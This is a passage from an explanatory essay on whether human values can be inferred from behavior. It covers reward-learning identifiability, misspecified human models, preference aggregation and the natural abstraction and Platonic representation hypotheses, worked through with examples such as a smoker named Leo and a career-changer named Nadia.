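A learner could also study a million people and look for one planner that fits them all. That could reveal a lot about the habits they share. But reversing the planner and all million reward functions would leave every prediction unchanged. The program would need only one instruction to reverse all the signs, which would add almost no length per person.

Another option is to assume that people learn from their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who watches a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best available strategy shrinks toward zero over time. In general, the observer can learn only which action the learner prefers in each situation, not how much better it is than the others. To learn more, the observer needs a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality, which says that people choose an option more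 often the better it is for them.

The no-regret assumption rules out the reversed account of Leo. It implies that if he has had long enough to learn and still smokes at parties, he prefers smoking there. But it also rules out his first friend's view that he is stuck with a habit he would like to break.

### Looking inside the person

Someone's behavior might be ambiguous even though the process behind it is not. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think she probably will because of the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he will win because he seems confident. In this situation, her two possible reward functions are exact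 opposites.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which of two versions she was. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was below half. But reading the code would tell us this only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning represents that, and nothing in a brain is labeled.

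Sometimes even the full program doesn't reveal what an agent values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the switch is flipped back. The switch might force the machine to act against its preference for the first button, free it to act on a preference for the second, or change which button it prefers. Leo's smoking at parties could have any of these explanations. The company might overpower his wish to abstain, free him from guilt, or make him like cigarettes until he goes home.

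More hopefully, the shortest program for a person's behavior might contain something that works like a reward function. Suppose hundreds of Leo's habits depended on one list of scores, and any program without the list would be much longer. There would then be good reason to consider the list a real pattern. The degenerate pairs wouldn't undermine this, because they contain the program for his policy, and the shortest version of that program would include the list.

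But we couldn't tell from the list whether the scores measure what Leo wants or what he dislikes. If his brain selects the option with the highest score, he could be choosing what he wants most or what he dislikes most. This follows from the reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann applied to whole decompositions, though they didn't prove it for components inside a program.

A formal measure of goal pursuit has the same ambiguity. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a number. It measures how much better than random guessing we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that the system pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. A mouse that heads toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 both for the goal of getting the cheese and for the goal of avoiding it, because the measure allows for systems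 that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be given a negative sign whenever a system does worse at a goal than random behavior would.

That convention is sensible for the mouse but gives odd results for Leo. If he spends six evenings at home for every party, he abstains on six evenings out of seven, so he scores 0.28 for the goal of never smoking, with a positive sign. If he moves to a city where he goes to six parties for every evening at home, the sign becomes negative, although his policy hasn't changed. In both places, the goal of smoking at parties and abstaining at home gets the maximum score of 0.69. The measure therefore ranks the explanation that Leo makes no mistakes above the explanation that he wants to quit.

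### How many assumptions are enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as rational or as a plausible want, and that it can't get these from behavior alone. They hope that a few assumptions will be enough, with data supplying the rest. Readers of Armstrong's essay thought this might be easy. One pointed out that someone who uses a kitchen knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, is clearly not doing what they like least.

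Armstrong agreed that a single fact like this can eliminate a particular absurd account. But he thought that a vast number of others would remain, many simpler than the sensible one, and that excluding them all would amount to writing the reward function by hand. The reader replied that a few broad tests might remove most of the harmful accounts, and another reader proposed accepting only accounts in which people are much better than random at getting what they want. But if human actions were making some terrible future more likely than random actions would, a learner following this rule would conclude that people wanted that future. The discussion ended without anyone showing how many assumptions are enough.

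Assumptions can also come from labeled examples. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept that behavior alone can't identify a reward function, so they train a neural network on behavior paired with known rewards. The network learns to infer rewards without an explicit model of how people plan, and the behavior can be clumsy, mistaken or just a gesture. They prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method infers rewards as accurately as any method could from the same behavior, if new behavior comes from the same distribution as the training examples. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

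To use this method on Leo, developers would need examples of many similar people whose wants they already knew. If they labeled each person's wants by asking them, they would be assuming that the answers were sincere and well informed. If they reversed every label, the same method would learn the reversed wants just as accurately.

### How people read one another

People seem to infer values from behavior, even though the theorem shows that this can't be done from behavior and simplicity alone. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people maps of someone's walk through a neighborhood with several places to eat. In one, the walker headed for a vegetarian cafe but stopped at a donut shop. In the other, the walker took a longer route to the cafe to avoid passing close to the donut shop. Participants rated several explanations for the walk they saw, with the highest ratings going to yielding to temptation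 in the first case and avoiding it in the second.

The participants had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice, which helped them. But two visits don't prove that stopping for a donut was a lapse. The walker might have wanted variety, which was one of the explanations the participants rated lower.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so if people tend to agree about one another's wants and mistakes, they must be relying on something besides behavior and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this agreement by saying that people share normative assumptions. A machine with different assumptions could predict Leo's behavior just as well and attribute different wants to him. Wants inferred from his behavior alone are therefore artifacts of the learner, at least to the extent that they depend on its assumptions.

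There may still be a fact about what Leo wants. If he wakes up after every party wishing he hadn't smoked, the friend who urges him to smoke at home is wrong about him. The theorem shows only that even a complete record of his actions can't reveal what he wants without some assumption connecting what he does to what he wants.

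## How much do learned values change with the assumed model of human choice?

Behavior alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it, so methods for inferring rewards assume a planner, which is a model of how people choose actions based on what they want. Many reward functions fit the behavior even when the planner is correct, and an incorrect planner can lead a learner to the wrong reward function no matter how much data it has.

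Most methods use one of three planners, as Skalse and Abate explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An optimal planner always takes the best action. A Boltzmann-rational planner takes better actions more often, choosing action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking a, and β controls how reliably they choose well. A maximum causal entropy planner gives up some reward to keep its behavior varied. This may suit people who avoid plans that one slip would ruin, such as a train journey with several tight connections. All three usually discount future rewards by a factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.

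### What a correct planner leaves undetermined

Nadia can stay in her job, which we score as 0, or spend a year on a course and then start a new job. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 per year, and would choose the course 69 times in 100. The logistic function σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the course must be worth 0.8 more to her than staying. If c is her reward for the year of study and j is her reward for the new job, then:

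c + 0.9j = 0.8

One equation can't determine two unknowns, so Nadia might dislike studying (c = −1) and want the job (j = 2), or enjoy studying (c = 0.8) and not care about the job (j = 0).

These accounts differ by what researchers call potential shaping. For any function Φ that gives each situation a number, a reward function R₁ can be replaced by:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the action a, and s′ is the situation after it. Setting Φ to 2 for being on the course and 0 for everything else turns the Nadia who dislikes studying into the one who enjoys it. Starting the course then adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to her reward. Leaving it for the new job subtracts 2, which is also worth 1.8 after a year's discount, so the two changes cancel.

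Other changes to the reward function cancel out only on average. Suppose Nadia's bus has a free seat half the time, and her choices show that the ride is worth 1 to her on average. She might value a ride at 2 with a seat and 0 without, or at 0 with a seat and 2 without. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this kind of change redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They prove that unlimited observation of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution. If β is unknown, the scale of the rewards is also undetermined, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behavior unchanged.

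Behavior reveals less about a person's values if she is an optimal planner than if she is Boltzmann-rational. If Nadia always took the better option, her choice would show only that c + 0.9j is above zero, not that it equals 0.8. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so her mistakes show how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues find the same for comparisons between segments of behavior. A judge who never errs reveals only which segment is better, while one with Boltzmann noise also reveals by how much. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

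### Reusing a learned reward

None of this matters if a machine uses the learned reward in the environment where it was learned, with the same discount factor. Every reward function that fits a Boltzmann-rational Nadia then leads to the same recommended actions. But people usually infer rewards to get advice about new situations.

If the bus company adds enough seats for everyone, the ride is worth 2 to Nadia under one account and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment, redistribution can give the learned reward any expected value. A learner could avoid the problem by scoring only the act of taking the bus, but then it couldn't represent a preference for a seat.

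Potential shaping is safer when consequences change, because it preserves the best policy in every environment with the same discount factor. If the discount factor changes, shaping can alter which policy is best. The table shows how much better the course is than staying, under three accounts that all fit Nadia's choices at a discount factor of 0.9.

| Account of Nadia | Course | New job | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.89 | γ = 0.4 |
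|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys studying, indifferent to the job | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dislikes studying, wants the job | −1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.78 | −0.2 |
| Hates studying, longs for the job | −91 | 102 | 0.8 | −0.22 | −50.2 |

Observing choices under a second discount factor can show which account is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first count the degrees of freedom that a single policy leaves in the reward. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers, 10 too few to determine the rewards. They then prove that, for a maximum-entropy planner, behavior under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

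Suppose someone with the same rewards as Nadia but a discount factor of 0.4 chooses the course 45 times in 100. That gives c + 0.4j = −0.2. Subtracting this from Nadia's equation gives 0.5j = 1, so j = 2 and c = −1. Offering Nadia the new job without the course would also work, because it would reveal j directly.

It is hard to find people who have the same rewards and to know how patient each of them is. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two or three such people are enough, if the learner knows their discount factors. If the learner doesn't know them, Nadia's two equations have a solution for almost any pair of discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, j would be 5 and c would be −3.7. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the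 same problem in a toy environment with only two people to learn from. For every pair of discount factors tried, a reward function reproduced both people's behavior, and about 40% of those reward functions generalized poorly to new tasks.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

A learner that assumes the wrong model of human choice infers the rewards that would have produced the observed behavior if that model had been right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in the model still allow the learner to infer acceptable rewards.

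A learner that assumes the Boltzmann-rational planner can still identify the best actions under a fairly wide range of errors, as long as the real person takes every action at least sometimes and the best one most often. The exact pattern of mistakes doesn't matter. But if the learner must also rank all the other policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes the maximum-entropy planner can similarly be wrong about how much weight the person gives to variety, while one that assumes the optimal planner must be exactly right about how the person chooses.

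The condition that people usually do what is best for them is strong. Leo doesn't meet it if he smokes at every party while wishing he didn't.

With any of the three planners, a wrong assumption about the discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to can make the learned values wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of this effect with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a distance of 0.5 or more. This can happen because large rewards that almost cancel at one discount factor don't cancel at another, which is why a difference of 0.01 reverses the advice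 in the last row of Nadia's table.

Another of their examples concerns movement on a grid. On slippery ground, an attempt to go right is equally likely to lead straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. The average reward is 1 if every outcome is worth 1, and also if going straight is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2. On firm ground, where every attempt succeeds, going right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. A learner that is wrong about whether the ground was slippery may therefore learn the opposite of what the person wanted.

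The problem remains under more realistic discounting. Psychologists find that people discount hyperbolically, which means their impatience is greatest for short delays. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the argument to such discounting and shows that rewards can be indistinguishable under one discount function but produce different behavior under another.

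A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a shopper buys white bread because the brown has sold out, a learner that assumes both were available will infer that the shopper prefers white. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, show that such errors can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

### How likely are the worst cases?

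These results concern guarantees, which a single bad reward function can invalidate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines both the worst case and more typical cases.

Hong and colleagues' worst case is as bad as Skalse and Abate's. They prove that for any environment with a continuous range of actions, any assumed planner and any set of observations, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the planner predicts in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. But their proof constructs this person by changing behavior at the actions that happened to be observed, and real people are unlikely to have biases of that kind.

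Under a milder condition, a small error in the planner produces only a small error in the reward:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behavior

The divergence measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ in the situations the person actually visits. The constant c, unrelated to Nadia's, comes from the condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that making an option more rewarding never makes someone switch away from it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate shouldn't make them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but the condition seemed to hold for several natural biases.

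Researchers tested how the assumed model of human choice affects learned values, using simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong or cared too much about immediate rewards. They also collected data from 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the assumed planner from near-perfect play toward the way people really played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

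Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that their measure of error can be small for reward functions that recommend opposite behavior. The experiments also left very little to learn, which removed most of the ambiguity. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was the location of the landing pad, and in the simpler grid environments it was the value of reaching the goal.

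If the learner already knows that Nadia's reward for studying is −1, mistaking her discount factor of 0.9 for 0.89 changes its estimate of j only from 2 to about 2.02. If it knows neither reward, the same mistake can reverse its advice. So the optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible, and which one applies depends largely on how much the designers specify in advance. A learner that favors small rewards would also avoid the explanation with rewards of −91 and 102, but that preference is an inductive bias and isn't learned from Nadia's choices.

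### Do comparisons measure reward or regret?

The same problem arises when people compare behavior instead of demonstrating it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that most methods assume judges prefer the segment of behavior that earns more reward. Judges might instead prefer the segment with less regret, meaning that it falls less far short of the best possible behavior. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is:

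regret = V(start) − (reward earned + V(end))

V is the most reward obtainable from a given situation onward. Suppose a robot must leave a building and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it gets out. Two clips start five steps from the exit. In the first, the robot takes two steps toward the exit, and in the second, it takes two steps away. It earns −2 in both, so a judge who looks only at reward earned has no preference. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. Under the logistic formula, a judge who looks at regret has about a 98% chance of choosing the first clip.

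A learner that assumes judges compare rewards earned would attribute those choices to a reward difference of 4 between the clips. It would therefore infer that a step toward the exit earns 2 more than a step away. It might assign 0 to a step toward the exit and −2 to a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error, in which the learner estimates how good each step is compared with the best available step and treats that as the reward.

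Both readings predict the judge's comparisons equally well, but they lead to different behavior if the building changes. Suppose builders open a shorter way out that first leads away from the old exit. A robot that loses 1 point per step will take it. A robot with the scores 0 and −2 will keep to the old route, where it loses no points.

Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's score. Scores of 1.5 for a step toward the exit and −0.5 for a step away fit the comparisons just as well as 0 and −2. But a robot with the first pair of scores gains 1 each time it steps back and forth, so it would never leave. Adding a constant to every score was harmless when a reward model scored single answers, but it matters when behavior can continue for different lengths of time.

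Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare behaviors by regret, a learner that assumes they do can use unlimited comparisons to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If people compare by reward earned, the learner can't always do this, even when it assumes the correct model. In a grid environment where the researchers had set the true rewards, the regret model also predicted people's comparisons better and led to better policies. It may work less well when judges can't recognize good play, or when they approve of a bad decision because it turned out well by luck, such as buying a winning lottery ticket.

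The two readings coincide when both segments start in the same situation, involve no randomness and run to the end of the task. A language model's complete answers to the same request meet these conditions, so the ambiguity affects robots and multi-step tasks more than ordinary chatbot answers.

### One score for people who disagree

Reward models for chatbots have a different problem because they usually treat all judges as one noisy person. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when judges differ in ways the learner can't observe, standard preference learning amounts to a Borda count. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins.

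Suppose 100 raters compare a direct answer, an answer with caveats and an evasive answer to a medical question. Sixty raters prefer them in that order. The other 40 prefer the answer with caveats, then the evasive one, then the direct one.

| | Direct | With caveats | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Points from the 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| Best-fitting Bradley-Terry score | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |

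The answer with caveats wins, although only 40% of raters prefer it to the direct answer. The fitted scores imply that 58% do.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a similar example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, and expects a model trained on the average to become direct. That is right if those are the only two kinds of answer. Adding an evasive answer that hardly anyone wants makes the answer with caveats win instead, because it easily beats the evasive one.

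The result also depends on which pairs the developers show to raters. The equivalence with a Borda count assumes that they show every pair equally often. If they showed the answer with caveats alongside the evasive one less than a third as often as the other pairs, the direct answer would get the highest score, even though the raters' preferences were the same.

A Borda count isn't necessarily a bad way to choose, since nobody ranks the answer with caveats last and it may be a sensible compromise. But choosing a compromise over a majority favorite rests on a normative assumption. Gârbacea proposes that models learn each user's preferences within shared safety limits, which avoids some of this averaging but still requires someone to set the limits.

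### Learning human biases instead of assuming them

If so much depends on the planner, a learner could try to infer the planner too. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this by learning people's biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks, hoping the same biases would appear in all of them. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

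Knowing the bias would help. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared learners that knew how a simulated person was irrational with learners that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong model of choice hurt reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did, and some kinds of irrationality made rewards easier to infer. In one example, a person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward without noticing a more distant one. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality concluded that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

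Later researchers have made progress mainly by replacing general assumptions about human choice with narrower ones or with labeled data. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues assumed that people act sensibly on false beliefs about how the world works, and found that learning those beliefs made the inferred rewards more accurate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* treats only the discount factors as unknown. Its method could recover them given data from enough people, because no other discount factors allowed a reward function to reproduce everyone's behavior. Schwarzer and colleagues' supervised method relies on examples with known rewards.

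### What survives a change of planner

Some features of a learned reward stay the same when the assumed planner changes, while others can change completely.

| Change in the assumption | What survives | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| How noisy people's choices are (β) | The ranking of all policies | The size of the rewards |
| The form of the noise, if the best action stays the most common | The best actions | The ranking of the others |
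| The discount factor | The prediction of the observed choices | Which stage of a plan the person enjoys |
| What the person's actions lead to | The prediction of the observed choices | Which outcomes the person wants |
| Whether judges compare reward or regret | The ranking of complete attempts from the same start, if chance plays no part | The reward for each step |
| Whether judges are alike or differ | The order of options that everyone ranks the same way, if all pairs are equally common | The order of options they disagree about |

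The rewards for individual steps are often artifacts of the learner. A learner that wrongly gives Nadia a discount factor of 0.4 can still perfectly predict her choice between the course and her old job, and one that mistakes regret for reward can still perfectly predict choices between the robot's clips. But a learner that treats disagreeing raters as one person wrongly predicts that most of them prefer the answer with caveats, and developers could discover that error by checking its predictions for each pair of answers. To learn whether Nadia enjoys studying, they would need a new kind of evidence, such as whether she would take the new job without the course.

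## Why might different learners arrive at the same values?

The choice of planner would matter less if most learners ended up with the same concepts. People who have never met agree on what counts as a tree without being given a definition, most likely because trees stand out from their surroundings. If values stand out in human behavior in the same way, learners with very different designs might find the same ones. Researchers have argued for this kind of convergence using theorems about hidden variables and comparisons of neural networks. Most of that work concerns concepts in general, so applying it to values requires a further inference.

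### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would form because of how the world is structured. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth hypothesizes that such concepts exist, that they are mostly the ones people already use, and that they summarize information that is still relevant far from its source.

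Someone across a field can see a tree's height and whether it has leaves, but can't tell where each molecule of its bark is. The molecules affect the air around them, but the air's random motion soon erases the information about their positions. Wentworth argued in an earlier essay, *Alignment By Default*, that a learner with limited capacity will therefore keep the information that is available from a distance and drop the rest. A learner that could simulate every molecule in the forest wouldn't need the concept of a tree, but no real learner can do that. Wentworth has also proved what he calls the telephone theorem, which implies that in worlds where things directly affect only their neighbors, information survives over long distances only if it is passed along almost perfectly at every step.

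Wentworth also points to how quickly babies learn words. A baby can pick up "apple" from one or two examples, so babies must start with a short list of candidate concepts. Wentworth thinks that list comes from the world, but it could also come from an inductive bias that babies share because their brains are similar.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one learner can be certain that another has its concept in some form. They imagined two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about some data but explain the data with different hidden variables, or latents. The data come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

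- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For anyone who knows Λ, one part of the data gives no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, with at most ε bits of uncertainty left over.

Suppose a greenhouse is equally likely to be at 15 or 25 degrees. Each end has 25 sensors that read "cold" or "warm", and each sensor has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The temperature meets the mediation condition because the errors at one end are independent of the errors at the other. It also comes very close to perfect redundancy, because the majority reading at either end is wrong only about once in 2,700 times, which leaves less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the temperature. With one sensor at each end, redundancy would fail, because a single reading leaves 0.72 bits of the original 1 bit of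 uncertainty.

Bob may never think about temperature. He might instead keep track of the heater, the vents and the weather. But his variables have to explain why the two ends usually agree, and the readings at each end reveal the temperature, so his variables must also contain it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable meets the mediation condition to within ε_med bits, then:

H(Alice's natural latent | Bob's variable) ≤ ε_med + 2ε

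In the greenhouse example, if Bob's variables mediate exactly, they determine the temperature to within 0.01 bits. If his variable is also a natural latent, each learner's variable can be worked out from the other's.

Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use the complete list of readings from either end as his hidden variable, since either list trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if her variable can be computed from each list alone, which is what redundancy requires.

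The guarantee holds only if the learners make the same predictions, agree on how to divide the data into parts, and fully explain the connection between those parts. Some data also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and the parts are otherwise independent.

Even when the assumptions hold, Alice may have trouble finding her concept in Bob's model. A simulation of every air molecule in the greenhouse determines the temperature, but nothing in it is labeled "temperature". Wentworth makes the same point in *Alignment By Default* about a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people, which would predict everything they did and contain their values, but we would still have to work out where those values were.

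### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers can test whether different learners converge by comparing neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn only from pictures and others only from text.

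The numbers in two networks don't correspond one to one, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. Using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found each picture's ten nearest neighbors in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbors in a language model. If three of the ten match, that item scores 0.3, and the score for the pair of models is the average over all items.

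Among 78 vision models, those that could handle more tasks resembled one another more. Better language models also resembled vision models more, though the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Random lists of neighbors for 1,024 pictures would score about 0.01, so the similarity was far above chance, but most neighbors still differed between models.

Huh and colleagues offered several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favor simple solutions. They also proved that certain learners converge in an idealized world where each observation corresponds to exactly one event. These learners judge things similar if they often occur together. Apart from a constant, the similarity they learn is:

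similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If thunder and lightning each occur in 1% of moments and occur together in 0.5%, the ratio inside the brackets is 50. A learner that sees the storm and one that reads a perfect record of it get the same ratio.

Real pictures and texts aren't perfect records of the same events. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. Much of what people value is also hard to photograph, so agreement between vision and language models is weak evidence about values. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models agree but argues that this gives no reason to conclude they are approaching some deeper reality. It also points out that the proof assumes pictures and texts correspond one-to-one with events.

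### Tests of the Platonic hypothesis

Researchers still disagree about how much networks converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while other studies have found that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure similarity.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which bigger networks get higher similarity scores by chance. Networks with more numbers in each representation look more similar on some measures even if they are unrelated. Networks with more layers also have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly paired captions with the wrong pictures, repeated the whole search, and counted only similarity beyond what this produced.

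Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once. After the correction, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart they are.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also cast doubt on whether models agree about neighbors. When they used many more pictures, agreement fell sharply unless they also lengthened the lists of neighbors. Among recent models, agreement no longer rose with the strength of the language model. They concluded that models share only coarse structure. Two models might both group pictures of dogs together, for instance, but differ on which dogs look most alike.

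Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict partly because they measure different kinds of agreement. In a larger collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it, so the same test requires finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues also found that correcting the best score among many layers can remove the upward trend in CKA, but the trend remained when they compared fixed layers instead. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging on distances as well as neighbors.

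Some of the measured similarity between networks has causes other than learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained networks with random settings scored higher on CKA than trained ones. Because untrained networks have learned nothing from data, their scores must come from their design or from the flaws in CKA that Gröger and colleagues described. The same study found that similarity between language models fell from a CKA of 0.875 before they reached a decision to 0.274 afterward. This is a reason for caution about values, because two models could represent a dilemma in nearly the same way and still resolve it differently.

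### What people value and their values

Wentworth's hypothesis applies most directly to the things people care about. In the AXRP interview, he says he cares about trees, windows and his pants, but not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. If those things are natural abstractions, a machine can start with preferences over objects and events that people recognize, which is a much smaller set than every possible preference over arrangements of particles.

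This greatly reduces what a learner has to work out, but it leaves the most difficult part, which is how much a person values each thing. The accounts of Nadia's choice all included the same two things, a year of study and a new job, but differed on how much she wanted each. Similarly, a conservationist and a logger can have the same concept of a tree but value trees differently.

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would form a simple representation of human values. He later explained that by human values he had meant the things people care about, and raised his estimate for those to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, though perhaps only in a world populated mainly by human minds.

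Others think the answer depends on what the learner studies. One critic of the hypothesis expects that a learner given data on modern people would find something like human values, because those values explain so much of what people do. But the critic doubts that a learner given data on the whole universe, on animals or even on medieval people would arrive at modern values. Each new level of organization creates concepts that are hard to foresee from the level below, so nobody could derive the idea of a predator from rocks and weather. Another participant argued that most alien civilizations would probably have a concept of a sphere, but only those that had dealings with humans would need a concept of the human body's shape.

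That is a good reason not to expect a machine to discover human values without studying humans, but it doesn't make the values artifacts of the learner. The human body has a definite shape that any competent observer of humans can measure, even if most observers in the universe never do. Likewise, whether a value is an artifact doesn't depend on what the learner would have found in other data.

*Abstractions are not Natural* objects that for any concept one observer forms, someone could build another observer with different senses that misses it. A system without color vision, for example, won't form the concept of blue. But two systems with different senses receive different data, so the comparison doesn't show that blue is an artifact of the learner. The example does suggest that a machine that observes only people's clicks could miss values that are obvious from their faces.

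### Too many natural abstractions

A learner might also find several natural abstractions that all deserve the name "human values", a problem Steiner (2022) raised in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*. People describe one another in many ways, for different purposes, and the word "values" means something different in each. Steiner thinks that if one of these meanings is a natural abstraction, nearly all of them probably are, and there may be no sharp boundaries between them.

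Leo's "values" could refer to what he usually does, what he tells his friends he wants, or what he would endorse after careful thought. Each could help a learner predict part of his behavior. If two learners picked out different ones, they would give Leo different advice, even though both could have found a real pattern. Steiner concludes that the structure of the world provides most, but not almost all, of what a learner needs to pick out the right concept. The more similar candidates there are, the more carefully people have to specify which one they mean.

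A reply to Steiner holds that some abstractions are more natural than others. On this view, how natural a concept is depends on how strongly learning algorithms favor it, especially efficient ones, and how simply good models of the world can represent it. If one meaning of "human values" is much more natural than the others, most learners will settle on it.

The reply would work if the most natural meaning were also the one people wanted. But a learner can predict Leo's evenings well from his habits, while working out what he would endorse after careful thought takes far more effort. A ranking that rewards efficiency may therefore favor his habits. Its writer, who was openly unsure of the reply, guessed that the most natural concept would be something simpler that underlies the values we would want a powerful machine to pursue. A reader objected that this concedes the problem, because learners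 would then converge on a different concept from the intended one. Someone also has to choose which learning algorithms to count and how to weight them, and a different choice could reverse the order of two nearly tied concepts.

### From agreement to observer-independence

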